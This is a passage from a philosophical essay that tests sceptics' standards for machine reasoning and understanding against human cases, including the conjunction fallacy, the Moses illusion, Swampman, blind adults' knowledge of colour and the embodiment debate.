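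### The conjunction fallacy, false memories and the Moses illusion

One standard that people fail is freedom from systematic error. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken and very bright philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

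Fairer questions can reduce this error considerably, but they do not remove it. Someone might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still chose the conjunction. Wording made more difference in a problem about a health survey of men. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% made the error.

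Memory fails in predictable ways too. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read students lists of twelve words that were all associated with a word not on the list. A list might include "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". The students wrote down the missing word 40% of the time. On a later recognition test, they claimed to have heard it about as often as they recognised words that were on the list.

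In the *Moses illusion*, people overlook a mistake in a question. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) found that when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, about 80% of people who knew the story was about Noah answered "two".

Grzankowski and colleagues compare these errors with similar ones in LLMs. Early or smaller models also answered "two" to the question about Moses. An LLM that states something plausible but false may be making an error like recalling "sleep", since the false statement fits well with its context. In one riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some LLMs gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died in the crash, or to stress that the surgeon was a man. They seem to have recognised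 a familiar question and missed the change, as people do with Moses.

LLMs can also commit the conjunction fallacy. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares how probable people and six models rated the statements about Linda. On average, people rated "bank teller" 2.43 and "feminist bank teller" 3.38. All six models also rated the conjunction higher, four of them by a wider margin than people did. But researchers had set up these models as digital twins, meant to answer as particular people would, so the models may have been imitating a human error.

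Nobody concludes from these experiments that people cannot judge probabilities, remember words or understand questions about the Bible. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, psychologists take the conjunction fallacy as evidence that people use a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that works well in some situations and badly in others. This is a reasonable interpretation because many people avoid the error when the question is about 100 men, and the heuristic helps to predict when they will make it. So a system can reason and still make systematic errors. The same standard should apply to an LLM if it does well on other versions of the task and researchers have a tested explanation of where it goes wrong.

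*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* applies the parity argument to everyday reasoning. The researchers asked 142 people and 46 LLMs to choose the likelier outcome or cause in short scenarios. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Details that should have made no difference affected the answers of both people and models. In one scenario, some coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The researchers counted "colder" as correct, and 79% of people chose it. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

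The researchers also tested whether such errors were just lapses of attention, which would reveal little about whether people can reason. They gave a second group of 70 people some of the same questions twice, and people tended to repeat their errors and even justify them. The researchers conclude that if sensitivity to content showed that a system was not really reasoning, people would not be reasoning either.

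Their evidence is weaker for some scenarios than for others. If Ali turns on a stove when there is stew on the table, Ali is probably about to heat the stew. A person who answers "warmer" may have sensibly assumed this, though the story doesn't state it, and would naturally assume it again on a second attempt. Repeating an answer rules out a momentary lapse, but not a reasonable reading of the question that the researchers did not intend.

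### Errors that people rarely make

A sceptic can accept that humans also fail these standards but reply that machines make different kinds of mistakes. In the Linda problem, people who judge "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller" are misled by how well it fits the description of Linda. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 found many errors with no such explanation, such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

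*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 test of Jev, a model that makes fast choices between given options instead of writing text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original conjunction problem, but wrongly in all 500 trials of an adapted version about someone with a different description, where its average confidence was about 95%. It then broke the conjunction rule in 54% of 15,000 responses to 30 conjunction tasks. Jev had probably learned the answer to a famous problem without learning to apply the rule behind it.

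Familiarity with a puzzle can also interfere with answering an easy question that resembles it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description gives the answer, but OpenAI's model o1 produced what the paper calls "reasoning delirium", in which the original puzzle corrupted its reasoning.

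Some of the evidence does not support the sceptic. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a formal theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems, each designed to produce a particular fallacy. Among the 38 models tested, the more capable ones had a larger share of errors that matched the theory's predictions for people. They did not necessarily make more errors overall, and problems designed to produce human fallacies are not the best test for other kinds of error.

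Jev's other errors also looked more human. In an experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a prison sentence. Their average sentence was 5.3 months after a total of 3 and 7.8 months after a total of 9. When Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the total of two dice before a shoplifting case, its average sentence was 6.2 months after a 3 and 6.6 months after a 9. The irrelevant number shifted Jev's sentences in the same direction as the legal professionals', but by much less.

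If some machine errors really are unlike human ones, the sceptic can replace "makes no systematic errors" with a narrower standard, such as "makes no errors of the kind Jev made". If people meet that standard, the parity argument does not count against it. But the sceptic still has to explain why errors of that kind matter, because an error that is unusual among humans does not by itself show that a capacity is missing. For example, people who add on an abacus make different slips from people who add on paper, though both groups can add.

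Jev's errors also matter because a system that applied the conjunction rule should not go from always right to always wrong when the story changes. This is the robustness strategy again, and it would count equally against a student who had memorised the Linda problem but failed a disguised version.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* mentions people's ability to step back and see their mistake once someone explains it. This ability may set people apart, but if it were necessary for reasoning about probability, most of the students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman would have failed that standard too, at least on their first attempt. The study showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument is irrelevant to the question,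 but 65% of the students found it more convincing.

### Being able to explain

One possible standard for understanding something is being able to explain it. People do badly by this standard, and worse than they expect. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked sixteen graduate students at Yale to rate their understanding of 48 things on a scale from 1 to 7. The students then explained in writing, step by step, how four of them worked, such as a zip or a helicopter, and rated their understanding again. They rated it once more after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. The ratings fell as the students discovered how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In later experiments, they found that people overestimated their knowledge of facts, procedures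 and stories much less.

Rebecca Lawson (2006) directly tested people's understanding of bicycles. She gave participants an incomplete sketch and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. Some drew a chain around both wheels, or a bar joining the front wheel to the back one. Nobody could steer either bicycle, because the front wheel could not turn. Since some people draw badly, Lawson also asked participants to choose from four drawings of each part. Nearly half of those who rarely or never cycled still made mistakes. Regular cyclists did better but also made some.

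These results support the parity argument only for some capacities. Most of Lawson's participants could ride a bicycle, and all of them could presumably recognise one and use the word correctly, none of which requires being able to explain how the chain works. But someone who thinks the chain runs around both wheels does not understand how a bicycle works, so for that kind of understanding the sceptic can keep the standard and deny that those people meet it. The parity argument's third premise is that certain people have the capacity, and Rozenblit and Keil's experiment shows that their own confidence that they have it is poor evidence.

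*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) discusses critics who say that neural networks are incapable of "real" learning, which they think requires being able to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student does in proving a theorem. If this standard applied to every kind of learning, children would not really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. Buckner is suspicious of words such as "real" and "genuine" in these arguments because they have no fixed empirical meaning, which makes it easy to keep raising the standard, as sceptics did with crows.

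Asking for explanations is still reasonable. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that we use the concept of understanding to identify people we can trust and learn from. Both are harder when a person understands something but cannot show it. Queloz and Beckmann think these social pressures have pushed human understanding towards simple principles that we can demonstrate and pass on. If so, the ability to explain is often good evidence of understanding in people, but a poor defining requirement for systems that developed under other pressures. It can also be weaker evidence in LLMs, because the potemkin experiments found that they may define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

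### Generality

Some critics say that AI systems lack general intelligence because they are good at some tasks and bad at others. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree that unevenness rules out generality, and conclude that humans, whose abilities are also uneven, lack general intelligence too. In terms of the parity argument, they accept that humans fail the standard but deny that humans have the capacity.

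Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what we see. Our intelligence seems general to us because we do not notice the tasks we cannot do. Bats, for example, navigate by echolocation much better than we could. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs play far better, so Goldfeder and colleagues say that he is good at chess only by human standards.

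LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that the brain is approximately a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

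Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule might take 100 yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Most such rules follow no pattern, so learning one would require storing an answer for nearly every combination, which is impossible for a brain or any computer that people will ever build.

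Both sides have chosen a standard that cannot separate the interesting cases. Nothing has general intelligence if that means handling most possible problems, but even a short program has it if that only means being able to learn anything computable with unlimited time and memory. The program could try every possible program in turn, discarding those that didn't fit the data, and in principle it would eventually find one that did. Nobody would call it intelligent, because it would take longer than the age of the universe to learn anything difficult. People differ from that program in how much they can learn in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues end up close to this view, since they propose measuring a system by how quickly it learns new tasks worth doing.

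### Inflate and explode

One reason to be wary of arguments that nobody has general intelligence is that they may follow a pattern described in *Inflate and Explode* (Schwitzgebel, 2020). The pattern is to claim that things of some type must have a certain property, show that nothing has it, and conclude that no such things exist. For example, one could argue that there are no real heroes because real heroes must be morally flawless and nobody is. This argument inflates the concept of a hero and then explodes it, but it doesn't show that there are no heroes in the ordinary sense.

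The same form of argument is sometimes sound. Ghosts must be immaterial, so if nothing is immaterial, there are no ghosts. To tell the good cases from the bad, we can ask whether people would sooner give up the requirement or their belief that the thing exists. Someone who learned that magic was impossible should stop believing in witches. But when Copernicus argued that the Earth moves, people who had thought of it as the motionless centre of the universe gave up the idea that it was motionless. It would have been absurd to conclude instead that the Earth does not exist.

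Schwitzgebel argues against philosophers who deny that consciousness exists because nothing is, say, infallibly known or irreducible to physical processes. Schwitzgebel would rather define consciousness by examples, such as pains and visual experiences, and leave the disputed properties out. Keith Frankish, one of those philosophers, replies that such a definition picks out something real but isn't substantive. One could make the same complaint about defining reasoning as the sort of thing people do when they plan a journey or settle a bill. Examples alone don't tell us whether a new and very different system is reasoning, but they do prevent us from defining reasoning so strictly that the examples no longer count.

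By Schwitzgebel's test, Goldfeder and colleagues have rejected an inflated concept of general intelligence. Most people who say that humans have general intelligence would sooner give up the idea that it covers every possible problem than the idea that humans have it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, for example, never required it to cover more than human cognitive tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that the term matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because engineers who mistake human abilities for general ones may aim too low. That is a good reason to choose another goal, but it doesn't show that nothing has general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

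### The well-educated adult

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose a more modest standard of generality in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this by scoring AI in ten equally weighted areas of cognition, including reading and writing, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory.

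Some humans meet this standard, but many do not. Hundreds of millions of adults cannot read. Blind people would lose the marks for visual processing, and deaf people would lose those for hearing. Nearly all children would fall short. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories, but he could still hold a conversation, and two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, and Molaison would have done little better. That zero cannot by itself prove that GPT-5 had no intelligence, because it would prove the same of Molaison.

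Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they are defining a milestone for machines, which can be as demanding as they like, and not the minimum that counts as intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes expectations that have risen to PhD-level mathematics and prizewinning fiction, which very few people could meet. Such expectations are harmless as engineering targets, but it is a mistake to argue that a machine that falls short of them understands nothing, because the same argument would imply that a bright ten-year-old understands nothing.

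## Standards of inner make-up and history that humans fail

Tests can show whether people meet a standard of performance, but a requirement about what lies behind their behaviour is harder to check, because nobody can observe another person's experience directly. Sceptics about machine understanding often appeal to four such requirements: that a system have conscious experience, that its behaviour have no simpler explanation, that it have the right past, or that it have senses and a body.

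### Conscious experience

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, and the same would be true of a man. Two people could each believe that they alone think, and neither could prove the other wrong. Turing said that instead of arguing about this endlessly, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

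If we may call something a thinker only when we are certain that it has experiences, then none of us may call anyone else a thinker. Turing expected most of Jefferson's supporters to abandon their objection rather than accept that conclusion.

Searle considered a similar argument, which he called the other minds reply. According to this reply, if we know only from behaviour that other people understand Chinese, we should also accept that a computer understands it when it behaves as they do. Searle answered that the question is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He thought the Chinese room had shown that a system could run the right program and give the right answers without understanding anything. If so, understanding must be something more than running the program and giving those answers, however we find out about it.

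Turing's argument works against an evidential standard, but Searle is defending a constitutive one. A sealed box can contain a coin even if nobody can open it. Similarly, someone who thinks that understanding consists partly in experience can say that all normal people meet this standard, even though none of them can prove it to the others. To use the parity argument against this view, we would need a person who understands without having experiences, and nobody has identified one.

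The parity argument does count against the stronger requirement that every act of thought must be conscious. Shevlin notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that psychologists routinely study unconscious perception and language processing, and that therapists discuss unconscious motives. Millikan (1996) recalls in *On Swampkinds* that the idea of unconscious thought once seemed contradictory. She thinks this was a mistake, because we can call a state a thought if it resembles one in every other way that matters to us. A defender of the experience requirement can accept this and still say that a thinker must be conscious some of the time.

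Sceptics can also ask for reasonable evidence of experience instead of certainty, and other people easily provide it. Searle gave two reasons for attributing mental states to dogs: we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Both reasons apply to other people, but at most the first applies to a chatbot.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have less evidence to judge a chatbot by, but they doubt that having skin or a circulatory system matters in principle. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen-pal. Harnad thought we would never need to see the pen-pal to conclude that it had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to change our verdict just because it turned out to be a machine.

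It would be arbitrary if we learned nothing else. But a lifetime of thoughtful letters used to be excellent evidence of a mind partly because only people could write them. If we discover that a company trained the pen-pal to continue human letters, we have a new possible explanation of what it wrote. We could then reasonably reconsider whether the pen-pal has a mind, although it would be hasty to conclude that it doesn't. Searle similarly said that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would rightly credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

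### "Just" predicting tokens

Searle's remark suggests that a complete explanation in terms of programs or circuits leaves nothing that a mind is needed to explain. Many people now argue in the same way that an LLM cannot really be thinking because it is just predicting tokens, or just multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Hussain and colleagues call such claims *justaism*, a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They complain that people who make these claims often fail to say which capacity an LLM lacks.

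If having a lower-level explanation ruled out thought, people could not think either. Neurons produce everything we say, and a detailed enough account of them need not mention beliefs. Hussain and colleagues make the same point jokingly by calling humans "just next-child producers", because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. They acknowledge that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than the text used to train LLMs, and so more favourable to the development of thought. But they point out that some prominent theories treat prediction as a basic task of the human brain. If prediction is too simple to produce thought, those theories imply that people may not think.

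*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) notes that, on a still more reductive view, LLMs do not even predict words, because all they do is crunch numbers. Most people who say "just a next-token predictor" would say this leaves something out, since developers train the network to make those numbers predict text. If so, they already accept that a higher-level description can be true and informative even when a lower-level one is complete.

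Shevlin makes a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. Take the way people detect temperature:

- The *purpose* is to tell whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold.
- The *procedure* is to compare the activity of cells that respond to warmth with the activity of cells that respond to cold.
- The *physical mechanism* consists of nerve cells in the skin, which send signals through the spinal cord to the brain.

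All three descriptions are correct, and none is a reason to doubt that a shivering person feels cold. "Predicts the next token" describes an LLM's purpose and "multiplies matrices" describes its procedure, so neither phrase settles whether a psychological description also applies.

Sometimes, though, a lower-level explanation does show that a psychological one is mistaken. Grzankowski and colleagues call this way of arguing the *etiological strategy*, because it appeals to the causes of a system's behaviour. When the aim is to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, they set two conditions:

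1. The explanations must compete, so that accepting the lower-level one requires rejecting the mental one.
2. The lower-level explanation must be the better of the two.

The objection "It's just predicting tokens" usually fails the first condition. A model that has to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" might find the next word by reasoning or by remembering the example, and it would be predicting a token either way. A few philosophers hold that explanations in terms of neurons compete with explanations in terms of beliefs even in people. They can consistently dismiss the beliefs of LLMs, but they must also deny that beliefs explain what people do. Fodor wrote that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting something is not literally what makes him reach for it.

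The second condition is also hard to meet. An explanation without mental states is simpler in that it posits fewer things, but "predicting tokens", as we saw, fits whatever an LLM writes. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If an LLM passes this test because it keeps track of what people believe, it should also do well on different stories about mistaken beliefs.

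A sceptic might reply that their explanation also makes a prediction, namely that the model will fail when researchers alter the story. Some models have failed in this way. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this prediction comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model can predict tokens by matching patterns or by tracking beliefs, so the fact that it predicts tokens does not by itself imply that it will fail.

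The sceptic should therefore argue for the more specific hypothesis. "It just looks for key words" is a good objection to ELIZA because we can use it to predict where the program will go wrong. A program that asks about the user's family whenever "my" comes before "father" will do so even when someone types "My favourite scientist is the father of modern physics." No similar account of human conversation is true, so the sceptic can raise this objection to ELIZA without it also applying to people.

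The sceptic has a stronger case when an LLM reports experiences. Developers train LLMs on enormous amounts of text in which people describe pain, joy and boredom, so we should expect the models to produce such descriptions whether or not they feel anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the hypothesis that the model is conscious. According to Shevlin, it threatens that hypothesis more than the remark about matrices does, because it identifies an earlier cause that would have produced the reports anyway. The remark about matrices describes the system at one of Marr's levels, and descriptions of the same system at the same time can be true together at several levels.

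People, like LLMs, learn the word "toothache" from others, but a child learns to use it when a tooth hurts, from adults who can see the tears and the swollen cheek. An LLM learns it from text in which other people have used the word. When a person says "I have toothache", the pain is normally part of why they say it, whereas an LLM could write the same sentence because similar sentences followed similar text.

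This removes most of the report's value as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model feels nothing. The same doubt doesn't apply to every capacity. A model can write "I am in pain" without being in pain, but if it reliably gives the right answers to new sums, something in it must be working them out.

Hussain and colleagues also discuss the objection that an LLM is "just a machine". In its strongest form, the objection defines thinking as something only humans do. The parity argument does not work against that requirement, because every human meets it. The better reply is that the definition would also prevent us from attributing thought to chimpanzees. Hussain and colleagues note that research on animals progressed when scientists began to apply concepts such as emotion and self-awareness to other species. Searle also rejected the "just a machine" objection, arguing that people are machines.

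### The right past

Other sceptics argue that the way an LLM was produced makes understanding impossible for it, not merely unnecessary to explain what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which denies that LLMs' text expresses any intention to communicate, partly because the models' training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's thoughts while learning to predict what they write, or from the human ratings used in later training. They also doubt that anyone yet knows what history a system needs in order to understand.

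Swampman is the standard test case for any such requirement. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman walks home, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

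Davidson nevertheless says that Swampman cannot recognise his friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean "house" by the sound "house", because he did not learn it in circumstances that would give it that meaning. Davidson doubts that Swampman has any thoughts. Many people find this unbelievable and conclude that thinking cannot require a history.

However, this has an unusual weakness as a parity argument. It needs humans who fail the standard but plainly have the capacity, and no actual person fails it, because every actual person has a past. Swampman does fail it, but he is imaginary, and the two sides dispute whether he has the capacity.

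Millikan, who holds that thought requires an evolutionary history as well as a personal one, accepts that Swampman does not think. One of her reasons is that his organs came together by accident and so have no function. An ordinary eye is for seeing, so it can see well or badly. Swampman's brain is not for anything, so nothing determines whether he is using it correctly. She infers that he cannot think anything true or false, and therefore does not think.

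Her other reason concerns mistakes. Suppose that Swampman sees the sister of Davidson's wife in the garden and takes her for the wife. This is an error only if something makes his thought about the wife in particular, rather than about either sister. One proposal is that the thought is about whoever *would* cause it in normal conditions, but Swampman has no earlier life to show which conditions are normal for him. The situations he might have been in include ones where the wife is in disguise, or where her double from Australia has moved in next door. Millikan argues that there is no principled way to choose among these possibilities without looking at history. Davidson's history with one particular woman helps to settle whom his thought is about.

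Defenders also argue that our first reaction to Swampman is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Dretske's example of a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the part resembling a fuel gauge does not respond to the amount of fuel. We are inclined to say that the gauge is broken. But nobody designed it to measure anything, so it has no function that it could fail to perform. Perhaps we credit Swampman with thoughts for the same reason, because in real life something that looks so well designed always has a history of design or selection.

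Kidney failure shows why history might matter. A patient's failed kidneys no longer filter blood, but they are still kidneys. If we classified organs only by what they can do now, we would count Swampman's working kidneys as kidneys but not the patient's. We can tell from their history what the patient's kidneys are supposed to do, and defenders use history in the same way to explain how a belief can be false.

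Consciousness is a more serious difficulty for them. Many philosophers think a person's experience at any moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman has experiences as soon as he appears. He might then have a sensation of red, and it would presumably seem to him that he was seeing something red. That looks like a mental state about something red, which on their view he cannot have. Some defenders, including Dretske, avoid this result by denying that he is conscious, but then they have to say that he would feel no pain if he burnt his hand and screamed.

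Millikan denies that the dispute about Swampman is merely verbal, because the science of human psychology describes members of a species with a shared history, and Swampman is not one of them. She considers the possibility using an example from William James, whose friends argued about whether a man had gone around a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree. The man had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. "Going around" usually involves both, so usage had never settled whether the phrase applies when only one is true. Thinking and having a past also normally go together, so usage may not have settled whether Swampman thinks. His new neighbours could still predict what he would do by treating him as someone with beliefs, so for that purpose his missing past would make no difference.

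The parity argument does succeed against a requirement that people acquire every meaningful inner state through their own learning. Newborn babies turn towards faces before they have had much chance to learn what a face is. Natural selection can explain what this response is for, so a theorist who holds that meaning requires a history should accept evolution as well as learning.

Training selected an LLM's inner states, so an LLM is not in Swampman's position. Davidson's view is less restrictive than his example suggests. In a footnote, he says that an object made by accident or by people could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a suitable history.

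### Blind people's knowledge of appearance

A standard for understanding might require a history of seeing and touching things. In a simple version, nobody can understand a word for something visible without having seen that thing. By that standard, people blind from birth would not understand words such as "red", "glance" or "sparkle".

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe their study of a blind child called Kelli. When they asked her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. When they told her to touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. When they then let her look, she explored it with her hands. She had connected "look" with her own way of finding out about objects and distinguished it from mere touching.

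Blind adults also know a great deal about other people's vision. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Both groups distinguished brief looks, such as peeking, from long ones, such as staring, and steady light from flashing light. For the visual verbs, the researchers could not tell the two groups' judgements apart.

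Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is less complete. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. Participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked out the animal whose shape differed from the others. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

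The pattern of disagreements suggested that the blind participants had worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they might infer that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. The result for colour is further evidence that they had not relied mainly on sighted people's descriptions, such as that elephants are grey. The researchers found that colour was the aspect of an animal's appearance that sighted people could most easily put into words, so blind people who relied mainly on descriptions should have done best on colour.

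In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested more than knowledge of individual facts about colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. Both groups also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Someone can therefore understand these explanations without knowing which colours the things are, or ever having seen colour.

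These experiments refute the simple requirement, unless "understanding colour" means knowing what colours look like. Philosophers who think that grasping a fact about red requires experiencing red can still hold that view about this kind of understanding, but they cannot use it to show that blind people, or machines without cameras, understand nothing about colour.

A defender of a broader requirement can fairly reply that blind people have other senses, know about fur because they have stroked cats, and learned to talk with people who shared their surroundings. Understanding may not depend on any particular sense and still require at least one. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned language through touch. Nobody has learned a language with no senses at all, so no human case shows that perception is unnecessary. The evidence from blindness makes it more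 plausible that an LLM could learn about appearances from text, but it cannot show that text is enough.

### Stephen Hawking and the need for a body

Besides receiving information through our bodies, we learn by moving around and handling things. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that LLMs have general intelligence and deny that it requires a body. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment at Daily Nous, they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They conclude that the ability to move is separable from general intelligence.

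The reader, Will Conner, objects that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative, with the help of technology. Hawking had also learned through a body, since he spent his childhood walking, talking and handling objects before doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21. His case shows that someone can keep their intelligence after losing most of their ability to move, but not that they could have acquired it without ever moving.

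The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is a better example for Chen, Belkin and colleagues. He was born with severe cerebral palsy, never walked or spoke, and typed with a stick attached to his forehead. He published his first book at fifteen and later won the Whitbread Book of the Year. Nolan could hardly have learned language by handling objects in the usual way, so the parity argument counts against requiring normal movement even during learning. But he could see, hear and feel, and other people responded to him, so his case does not show that a mind can develop without a body.

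Chen, Belkin and colleagues also appeal to two imaginary cases, a disembodied alien that communicates by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. They think people would call both intelligent. Whether the brain is intelligent may depend on how it got there. A brain removed from an adult would have a lifetime of bodily experience behind it, as Hawking's did, but there would be little reason to expect a brain grown in the vat with no input to know anything. Daniel Story, another reader at Daily Nous, objects that if controlling one's movements is an important cognitive task, an alien without a body might be highly intelligent and still not meet Chen, Belkin and colleagues' own definition of general intelligence, which covers almost all human cognitive tasks.

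They suggest that requiring a body reflects a bias towards humans. That is unfair to many of their opponents, who readily call octopuses intelligent. As Conner understands these opponents, they value a body because it lets a system act on its surroundings, see what happens and adjust. Hawking and Nolan both met that requirement, so their cases give no reason to abandon it.

An LLM answering a single question on its own barely meets this standard. But as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, developers can connect a model to tools and feed the results back to it, so that its predictions become choices of action. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the mistake is learning from the effects of what it did. If feedback is what matters, such a system has some of what a body provides, at least when working with software. It can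 still learn how heavy a rope is or whether a knot will hold only from what people have written or what instruments report.

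## How much evidence to ask for

The parity argument concerns what a capacity requires. A sceptic can accept that understanding requires the same things of people and machines and still ask machines to pass more tests, because the same behaviour may be good evidence of understanding in a person and poor evidence in a machine. The sceptic could give the same answer to Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who complain that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than LLMs now provide.

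### Where the answers came from

Tim Maudlin gives this answer in the comments at Daily Nous. On his account, we start from what we do when we work something out, and we call others intelligent if we have good reason to think they are doing something similar, not just getting the same results. We have such a reason if we know that a human wrote the answers without looking anything up on a phone.

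Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. In an ordinary grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that a pear grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had been making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough. The pear would look the same, but we would know of another way something could come to look like that.

Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien than he would a present-day computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved, as we did, while a large team of engineers built the computer. The argument therefore does not depend on a preference for humans or living tissue.

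Maudlin is right that the origins of a machine's behaviour can be relevant evidence, but it is hard to say how much they should count. He admits that we do not know how our own brains produce intelligent behaviour, so we cannot yet say how similar a machine's methods would have to be. When another reader asked whether a machine's results could ever be enough on their own to show intelligence, he said no, because a huge look-up table could produce the same results. Like Block's machine, the table is an objection to defining intelligence by results, but we can still treat results as evidence.

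Babic and Wilson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about consciousness in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*. Philosophers have proposed several ways of showing that other people are conscious, and Babic and Wilson argue that even those that work for people and some animals are unlikely to work for AI. They doubt that we can establish either that an AI system is conscious or that it is not.

Gilestro offers a test of how much someone relies on a system's origins when judging its intelligence. Suppose an existing LLM had arrived on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and inner states but no record of how it was made. Many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the actual LLM. Gilestro does not call them inconsistent, since how a system came about is evidence of what kind of system it is. But that evidence should matter less as we test the system and examine its inner workings.

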